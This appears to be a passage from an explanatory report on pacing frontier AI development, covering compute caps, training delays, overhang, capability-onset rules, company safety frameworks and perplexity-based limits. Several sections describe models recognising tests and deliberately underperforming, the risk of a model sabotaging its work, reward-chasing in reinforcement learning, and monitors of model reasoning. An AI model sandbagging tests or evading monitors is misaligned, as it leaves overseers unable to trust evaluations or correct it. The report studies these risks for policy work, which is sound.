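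A limit on the share of computing power used for research still lets research compute grow as a company's total grows. In Larsen and Dean's example, lowering the share from 64 percent to 15 percent cuts research compute to less than a quarter of its original amount. But if the company's total computing power doubled every year, research compute would return to its original amount after a little over two years. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a tighter stopgap, which could limit spending on research compute to zero or to 10 percent of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026. That limit is a fixed amount, so it doesn't rise when a company builds another data center.

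Westover would rather limit inputs than stop companies only when auditors find a particular model unsafe. The science of risk assessment isn't mature yet, and a company that waits until it's close to danger may not be able to stop in time. Limiting inputs avoids both problems, but it also slows harmless research.

Calero acknowledges another weakness of company-level limits. They mainly restrict the leaders, so smaller rivals can catch up, and ideas still spread between companies. Slowing American companies could also help Chinese ones. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of its chips sets a company back less than one might expect.

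### Separating safety research from capabilities research

Anyone who caps capabilities research has to decide which work counts. Larsen and Dean would include all work that makes models more capable to any degree, even if it also makes them safer. They admit they can't give a crisp definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work outside the cap.

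This broad definition would prevent a lot of cheating, but it would also cover valuable safety work. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the ones they like. Safety researchers helped develop it to get models to do what people want, and it also helped turn text predictors into useful products like ChatGPT. Under the cap, such a project would compete for limited compute with work that only makes models more powerful, and a company under commercial pressure would often choose the more powerful models. A narrower definition would protect the project but encourage companies to relabel capabilities work as safety work. A team that makes AI agents more reliable could honestly say that it reduces accidents, while the company also gets agents that are better at AI research.

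Regulators would have trouble telling which description is more accurate, because the company's researchers know much more about the work. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a publication requirement to avoid this question. Companies would have to publish the results of work done with their safety allocation and, by default, the code. A company could still use that allocation for capabilities research, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with all its competitors. Auditors would mostly need to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

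Publication could also force safety researchers to study less realistic systems, because companies wouldn't want to use their best code and models in experiments if that meant revealing how they work. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for more. But the auditors would have to make sure that companies still publish any progress on capabilities. In contested cases, they would therefore have to decide what counts as such progress, a judgment that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

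Publishing capability gains also removes one company's advantage by giving the gains to everyone else, including developers in countries with no cap. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it toward 25 percent only if the research turns out to be mostly about safety. Publication seems well suited to a small trial like this. At 25 percent, a modest rate of leakage into capabilities work could matter more than the 5 percent that companies openly spend on capabilities.

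### How much a large cut would slow progress

A simulation based on the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress, estimated that cutting a company's research compute to a tenth would make progress through the period of rapid automation about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Advances that would have taken two months would take a year.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because research doesn't depend only on computing power, and because better software can partly make up for fewer chips. Right after the cut, capabilities grow at a tenth of their previous rate. Growth then recovers somewhat as researchers continue to improve the software. By the time the company reaches any given level of capability, it has better software than it would otherwise have needed, but it has also used up more of the easy discoveries. The long-run slowdown, N, is approximately:

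N = (r × 10^b)^(1/(1 + b))

Here r is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and b represents how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If they barely get harder, b is close to zero and the slowdown is about r. If they get harder very quickly, software can't compensate and the slowdown approaches ten. For example, if research effort falls to a quarter and b is 1, the slowdown is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

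To simplify the estimate, the modelers assumed that the company cuts experiments, AI research agents and final training runs in equal proportion. They also assumed that training is one continuous process, so the company never has to restart from scratch, which would add to the slowdown. They treated experiments as the main bottleneck and assumed that research effort responds to computing power in the same way across the whole tenfold range. They based that response on a poll of AI researchers. The greatest uncertainty is how fast software is improving now. If the cut came two years before AI fully automated software engineering, the median slowdown would be closer to fivefold.

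The comparison also holds computing power constant after the cut for both the restricted and the unrestricted company. Real companies are still adding chips, so the sixfold figure can't be applied directly to a percentage cap. A 15 percent cap makes a smaller initial cut and lets research computing power grow again as the company expands.

A cap might slow progress a lot but at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project found that holding research to a constant share of computing power adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with safety research. A regulator could tighten the cap as capabilities grow, but would then need good measurements of those capabilities. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap combined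 with a waiting period the best approach if politics allows it.

### Delaying the start of a training run

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is a real example of a limit on training that leaves research alone. The company announced on November 30, 2026, that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the company would use the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, and would wait longer if progress by January wasn't good enough. He called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

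The delay probably sets capabilities back by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modeled the delay and found that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can continue their experiments in the meantime, so when the run begins they'll have better methods than they would have had in November.

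The delay could still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as giving the security team six more weeks to protect a model's weights, whatever the research team does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's actions first steps toward the legislation he wants, and he still opposes stopping AI development altogether.

Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The post concedes that Anthropic probably did move the date, because the company also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for its stock market listing, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But a law that regulated start dates would also depend on dates that outsiders can't easily confirm. A company could announce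 an early date that it never expected to meet and then claim credit for the delay.

### Overhang

Delaying training runs could make progress more dangerous later. While companies wait, chips get cheaper and researchers find better algorithms. When the delay ends, companies can use these improvements at once, and capabilities may jump. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang.

Calero applies this objection to the best-known pause proposal, a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt to training any model more powerful than GPT-4. A short pause delays progress, but it doesn't necessarily add time at the stage just before dangerous capabilities arrive, when preparation is most useful. If companies are still catching up when they reach that stage, they could pass through it faster than they would have without the pause. Lifland adds that unused algorithms are a security risk,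 because spies can steal them while the company waits for permission to train.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limits on training compute lead to rapid progress later only if progress can largely catch up to where it would have been, and either the policy ends suddenly or companies evade it. A ceiling that rises gradually avoids the sudden end. Progress may also be unable to catch up fully, because some discoveries depend on large models. Calero gives the example of AI reasoning methods, which wouldn't have worked on a model as small as GPT-2, no matter how many experiments researchers ran. A limit that lasted for years might also reduce demand for chips and slow improvements in hardware, though Calero isn't confident about this.

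Capping research compute deals with part of the problem, because researchers make fewer discoveries that they can't use, but it does little about the chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company still owns all of its hardware, and if a new government repealed the cap, it could return to using 64 percent of that hardware for capabilities research almost immediately. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about international agreements. If one collapsed, the idle or diverted chips could enable a very fast takeoff, so the group's longer-term plan includes a way for countries to destroy each other's computing power.

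The overhang argument is therefore convincing against a short pause on training runs but much weaker against a long-lasting limit that also covers research. Even then, the political risk remains, because governments that design a gradual exit can't guarantee that their successors will follow it.

An overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce over time. As chips and algorithms improve, more developers can afford to reach the forbidden level of capability, and each has more to gain from breaking the rule. Regulators then have to loosen the limit or restrict improvements in chips and algorithms.

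### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would restrict the improvements through a treaty. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is one of the durable regimes that Larsen and Dean suggest preparing during the extra year their cap might provide. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. Unlike the thresholds in existing law, the 10^24 threshold is a ceiling. The example model with 200 billion active parameters would exceed it by a factor of 24, and even DeepSeek's V3 would exceed it by a factor of three.

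The draft has a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training. Without it, a developer could use reinforcement learning to make a powerful existing model much more capable while staying below the main ceiling. Under the draft, people could continue to use existing models.

To enforce such low limits, governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips than the data centers that train today's frontier models. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Each H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them running without interruption would need about two years to reach 10^24. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need at least that long to complete a prohibited run. However, monitoring such small clusters would require inspectors to deal with many universities and ordinary businesses.

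MIRI would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Otherwise, better algorithms would eventually allow developers to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^24 operations. Researchers can work on training methods with a few chips or a whiteboard, so inspectors couldn't detect all of this research by monitoring hardware. They would also need whistleblowers, interviews and legal penalties. Governments would have to accept far more control over what scientists study than a cap on companies' computing power would require.

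## The first appearance of a dangerous capability

Limits on computing power slow harmless research along with dangerous research. A rule that applied only once a model had a dangerous capability would be more selective, but regulators would need to know when a model had acquired one.

Capability onset is the moment a model first becomes able to do something dangerous. To write it into law, drafters would have to specify the tasks, how often the model must succeed, what tools and human help it gets, and how hard testers must try to bring the ability out. For example, a rule might apply once a model can complete at least half of a fixed set of 50 hacking tasks, working alone with standard tools and ten attempts at each.

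Even the number of attempts can decide the result. Suppose a model succeeds on 20 percent of single attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Still, a model that is well below a 50 percent threshold with one attempt could be well above it with ten.

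### Four possible dates

An ability is latent when training has put it into the model's weights, whether or not anyone knows how to bring it out. For example, users of older models got better answers by asking them to reason in writing, which the models could already do. Extra training can bring out a latent ability or teach the model a new one, so this definition needs a limit on how much extra training counts as bringing an ability out.

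The ability becomes elicitable when a competent tester using current methods could find it, and it is observed when the company's own test finds it. Barring false alarms, the first date comes before the second, and the gap could be months. Precautionary onset is when the company can no longer rule the ability out. A careful company should reach this point before a test confirms the ability, and may reach it with a model that turns out not to have the ability.

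| Meaning of onset | What starts the duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | The weights contain the ability | Nobody can observe the date |
| Elicitable | A competent tester could find it | Auditors or courts must judge what a competent tester would have found |
| Observed | A test score crosses the threshold | A company can delay the date by testing rarely or badly |
| Precautionary | The company can't show that the ability is absent | Some harmless models face restrictions |

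A company can't comply with a duty that starts when a latent ability appears, because nobody can see when that happens. The possibility of latent abilities is a better reason for a standing precaution, such as protecting a model's weights from the start of training, since a thief might later find a better way to use them. A rule based on the abilities that testing could reveal would work more like negligence law, and a company could be liable for missing what a competent tester would have caught. A rule based on when an ability is first observed gives everyone a clear date, though often a late one. A precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on the company.

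OpenAI reached precautionary onset in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI based its assessment on preliminary tests from the previous few days and on expert judgment. It tightened its security, paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, and continued testing.

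### How companies look for onset

Developers test checkpoints during training and finished versions afterward. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, staff run a full assessment of a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first release outside the company. They use early-warning tests, which are based on specific threats and estimate how close the model is to a threshold. They also try to give the model the tools, supporting software and computing time that people will probably use with it later.

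Later versions get a quicker check after each round of post-training. Staff look at measures such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and they repeat the full assessment if new abilities could undermine the earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable. Google also sets alert thresholds below the most dangerous levels to leave a safety margin. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment, so Google calls in experts and prepares a response. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

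A model can also gain abilities after release, when someone connects it to new tools. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if post-training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk.

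Frequent testing and good testing can conflict. In a 2024 review of its first year of testing, kept in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that one set of tests had finished three days late because staff were improving how they elicited the model's capabilities. Some tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic had also promised a margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but in one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish that margin, and its methods couldn't predict capabilities with confidence. It judged that these lapses posed little risk and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

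### A worked example

Suppose a rule restricts any model that scores at least 50 percent on a set of 50 hacking tasks. A company tests a model on day 0, and it scores 20 percent. On day 42, it scores 60 percent.

On day 0, regulators see that the model is well below the threshold, so the rule requires nothing. On day 42, they learn that the model is above it, but they don't know when it crossed. If the score rose steadily, it passed 50 percent around day 32, and the restrictions started about ten days late. If a round of post-training produced the whole rise in the first week, the restrictions started about five weeks late. Staff could have been using the model throughout.

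Now suppose the company's testers were mediocre, and better elicitation would have added 15 points to both scores. The true scores would have been 35 and 75 percent, and if they rose steadily, a competent tester could have found the ability by about day 16.

The company had reason to worry even earlier. With only 50 tasks, a score of 20 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points. Adding that margin and the 15 points for weak elicitation to the score gives 46 percent, so on day 0 the company could only just rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. At the rate the model was improving, the company could no longer have ruled this out by around day 4. Precautionary onset was therefore on about day 4, elicitable onset on day 16 and observed onset on day 42. The model could have had the latent ability before the first test.

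A safety margin has to be at least as large as the rise between tests. An alert at 30 percent sounds cautious, but here it would have achieved nothing, because the first score was below 30 and the second was already above 50. The alert has to be set no higher than:

danger threshold − (fastest expected rise per week × weeks between tests)

If a model can gain 40 points in six weeks and is tested every six weeks, the alert has to be set at 10 percent to catch it before it crosses 50 percent. This model would have triggered that alert on day 0. A rise of 40 points in six weeks is about 6.7 points a week, so with weekly tests an alert at about 43 percent would be enough. If the rise was steady, the test on day 28 would have triggered it, a few days before the model crossed 50 percent. With tests six months apart, no margin would work, because a model improving this fast could go from zero to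 50 percent in under eight weeks.

A low alert level also catches many models that would never have become dangerous, so it should probably trigger only a light duty, such as more frequent tests. The formula depends on a forecast of the fastest possible rise, and past rates of improvement will be a poor basis for that forecast if AI starts to speed up AI research.

### What the companies' thresholds trigger

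By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use thresholds, but their current policies attach different duties to them.

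OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. If a model reaches "High," the company must secure it during development and may not deploy it until the risks are sufficiently reduced. If a model reaches "Critical," the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI hadn't yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

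OpenAI had to work out much of that response because of Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the first announcement, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, and it estimated that monitoring raised the computing cost of running the monitored models by roughly 20 percent. The company was also responding to the Hugging Face attack, so the threshold doesn't account for all of the slowdown.

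OpenAI has since added reviews that don't depend on a model crossing a threshold. Under the process in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before release.

Google has critical capability levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. For misuse, such as help with biological weapons, Google requires safeguards against harmful use only before external release. Until then, staff may use the model and continue training it if the weights are secure enough. Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches the protection of similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. For levels related to AI research and loss of control, Google also requires an approved risk assessment before "high-risk"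 internal use, but not before further training.

Anthropic's thresholds used to be the most directly tied to pacing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and centers on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that the policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The company has also clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

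| Company | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security controls at High; further safeguards at Critical | Safety review for any frontier model | No release at High or above until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks |
| Google | Adequate security for the weights | Risk assessment before high-risk use, for AI research and loss-of-control thresholds only | Safeguards and a risk assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels |
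| Anthropic | Plans for closer monitoring and alignment tests at the AI research threshold; a pause is optional | Internal review before use | Plans for tougher tests of safeguards, and public risk reports |

These thresholds slow development only if safeguards aren't ready. A company that secures its models quickly can keep training at full speed after crossing a threshold, and the company itself usually decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Legislators could copy the thresholds and attach a stronger duty, such as a fixed pause or a limit on further training.

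### Acting on earlier signs

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has suggested watching for the skills a model must have to perform a dangerous action. Its *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes arranging these skills on a scale, from basic abilities to ones close to an unacceptable risk, so that companies and governments could track a model's progress along it.

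Testing the steps of an attack separately could give more warning than testing the whole attack. If an attack has five necessary steps and a model has an independent 60 percent chance of succeeding at each, it completes the whole attack only 8 percent of the time (0.6^5). When its success rate at each step reaches 90 percent, it completes the attack 59 percent of the time. A test of the whole attack would show little for a long time and then a rapid rise, while tests of the separate steps would show steady improvement well before that rise.

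Apollo Research wants developers to tell government AI safety institutes about these skills as soon as they find them, before deployment. The institutes would warn one another and classify the most sensitive information. Companies could also write the skills into their safety policies as more specific triggers. Apollo Research suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, start building agreement on the list, and that a more formal process include standards bodies.

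A list like this could miss a model that reaches the same result by another route. A person or a separate program might supply the skill the model lacks. And many necessary skills, such as writing reliable code, are what customers pay for, so a rule that stopped training whenever a model acquired one would cover nearly every frontier model. Precursor capabilities are a better trigger for reporting and extra testing than for a pause. They would at least point to a particular danger, which general measures such as composite benchmark scores don't.

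### The date depends on the tester

Critics of onset rules can argue that onset has no true date, since better prompts or tools can reveal an ability that earlier tests missed. The candidate dates can be far apart, as they were for Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. On November 5, 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold. But according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day, it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

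Laws often set a date by convention when there is no natural one. A legal age of adulthood is useful even though people don't suddenly mature on their 18th birthday. A pacing rule could specify a test method and an elicitation budget, require companies to keep records, and have experts update the method as techniques improve. Companies would then know what they had to do, even if the official date of a capability's first appearance was somewhat wrong.

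The size of the error depends on the hazard. Google points out that outsiders trying to misuse a model may put much more effort into drawing out its abilities than the company's testers did, so misuse tests need a large margin. It doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google itself to use its models for AI research. It can also check for that ability by seeing whether its own research is speeding up, but this evidence arrives after the acceleration has begun. In a November filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterward.

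### Tests that no longer rule anything out

A test saturates when models score so high on it that it can't distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed one of its AI research thresholds, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. It believed that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but it still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and committed to similar reports for future frontier models.

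Harder tests help for a while. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to define at least one measurable risk level that their model hasn't reached, so there should always be a next level to test for. But writing a good test for that level may take longer than models take to reach it.

A company can also assume that a model has crossed the threshold without settling whether it has. In December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as if each new model could pose a "high" risk (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*). The question is then whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Treating every new frontier model as dangerous is a sensible response to saturated tests, but it gives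 up the main attraction of a capability trigger, which is that it spares harmless models.

### Models that recognize tests

A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. A model that detects a test could deliberately underperform on it, and 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could identify a test about half the time. Apollo Research warns that such awareness can undermine security assessments. Awareness alone doesn't show that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, since the model may still perform at its best, but it makes hidden abilities harder to rule out.

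Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations of its assessment. Models may recognize tests more often or have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

A model that knows it is being tested can deliberately fail a task it could do, so a low score shouldn't be enough to lift a duty. A high score can still trigger one, provided that the model hasn't memorized the answers, because a model can't choose to succeed at a task beyond its ability. Regulators could also ask for other evidence, including records of what the model does in ordinary internal use. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Methods for interpreting those workings are still imperfect, so they reduce the problem of deliberate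 failure but don't solve it.

### Reasons not to look

If finding a dangerous ability forces a company to stop, its managers have a reason to test late, test badly or not test at all. The simplest remedy is to require tests on a schedule, for instance every time training compute rises by a set amount and after every major round of post-training. This prevents a company from skipping tests, but not from doing them badly.

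Outside testers can address the quality of the tests. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, and for independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risks were unacceptable.

OpenAI has begun a voluntary version. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short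 of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people inside the company for four months, and it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Secrecy also limits what the public learns from these assessments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. A regulator with a legal right to see the full evidence could check the conclusions without making the evidence public.

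The choice of onset date can also change a company's incentive to test for a dangerous capability. If a rule applies only once the capability is observed, a company that doesn't test can carry on. A precautionary rule gives the company a reason to test, because it has to stop or add safeguards until it can show that the capability is absent. The company would still have an incentive to produce reassuring results, so a precautionary rule also needs outside testers.

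## General measures of capability as a limit

Tests for particular dangers can find only the dangers someone thought to test for, and testers have to keep replacing those tests as models improve. The alternative is to measure a model's overall ability with one number and agree on a level that no developer may pass until safety work reaches a stated milestone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most prominent proposal of this kind on November 22, 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He would base the limit largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

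### What perplexity measures

As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

Here N is the number of tokens, p is the probability the model gave to each correct token, and the sum runs over the whole text. In words, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

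average negative log-probability = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39

perplexity = e^1.39 = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

OpenAI's published scores are below 1, which is possible because they are log-perplexities (the number on the first line of the calculation) and can be as low as zero. Researchers also call this number cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, GPT-4's score of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5.

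The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model that had memorized this text would get a misleadingly good score. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of online notes, say the codebase works well as a test because they know it isn't public.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored 0.91 and could reason usefully in writing. OpenAI's models became very strong at hacking and mathematics below 0.8, and one that scored about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

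### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki describes AI development as building a good predictor and then using prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to draw out abilities it already has. If he is right, perplexity tracks the part of the process that creates new abilities, including ones nobody is testing for. Perplexity has also remained useful for longer than most benchmarks. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but OpenAI still relies on perplexity.

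The score also doesn't depend on whether people or AI agents found an improvement. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

He wants companies to agree on a first limit and on the milestones they must reach before exceeding it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He expects further transformative abilities in models with a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to have shared norms for evaluating such a model, and for attacking its safety case to find flaws, by the time anyone first uses it.

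OpenAI may reach that range soon. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives scores of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Another drop of the same size would bring OpenAI's score to about 0.70.

Pachocki's proposal leaves out much of what a rule would need. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

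### Altman and Brockman's evolving limits

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarizes their two principles: the limits should evolve, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold.

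Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. Like Pachocki, they would tie the first threshold to monitorability, meaning how well people can oversee what a model is doing. But their reasons would justify a limit even with excellent monitoring, because a company could meet Pachocki's milestone and still have a model that Altman and Brockman would consider too far beyond human ability. In a post on X, Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as people become more capable.

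Perplexity is poorly suited to a limit defined relative to people. Nobody judges human intelligence by how well someone guesses the next token of a computer program, so regulators couldn't use a score of 0.70 to work out how far a model exceeds human ability and would need other tests.

### Comparing scores

Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare across companies, because each company uses its own training data and test text. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000-byte file. One divides it into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8 per token, while the other divides it into 200 longer tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.0 per token. Both total 200 over the whole file, but a rule that barred models scoring below 0.9 per token would allow only the second.

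Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens fixes this problem. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this measure, called bits per byte, in a post reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft had tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and got a log-perplexity of 0.819. It could compare the result directly because both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test a special case, and other companies would still need a common text that none of them had trained on.

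Even with a shared test, regulators would be unsure how far apart to set successive limits. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the lowest achievable score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If the minimum on OpenAI's test were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove about 15 percent of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about 38 percent. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring large leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits could allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

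His most important caveat is that letting a model reason at length makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity. Anthropic's reply centered on this point.

### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised Pachocki's openness and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit.

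Loss misses most of the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
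| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was 12 points more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic's losses look much lower than OpenAI's only because Anthropic uses different data and units.

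thezvi points out that pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company made nearly all of its progress in that period through later training and reasoning. Pachocki could reply that this training only drew out what the predictors could already do. Even so, anyone who chose a limit in 2023 by looking at what GPT-4 could do would have badly underestimated what a model with that score would later be capable of.

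Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Under a limit, companies would want their models to look weaker than they are. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which improves the model's predictions. A company could, for example, change how it does this, or train the model partly on a different objective, and get a worse loss without weakening the final product. This would hurt the company's business very little, because customers don't pay for a good loss score.

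His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put smaller models through much more reinforcement learning, and they might even move some ordinary text prediction into that stage. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a model can learn to chase rewards if even one of the thousands of training tasks rewards the wrong behavior. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train models, which would create an overhang.

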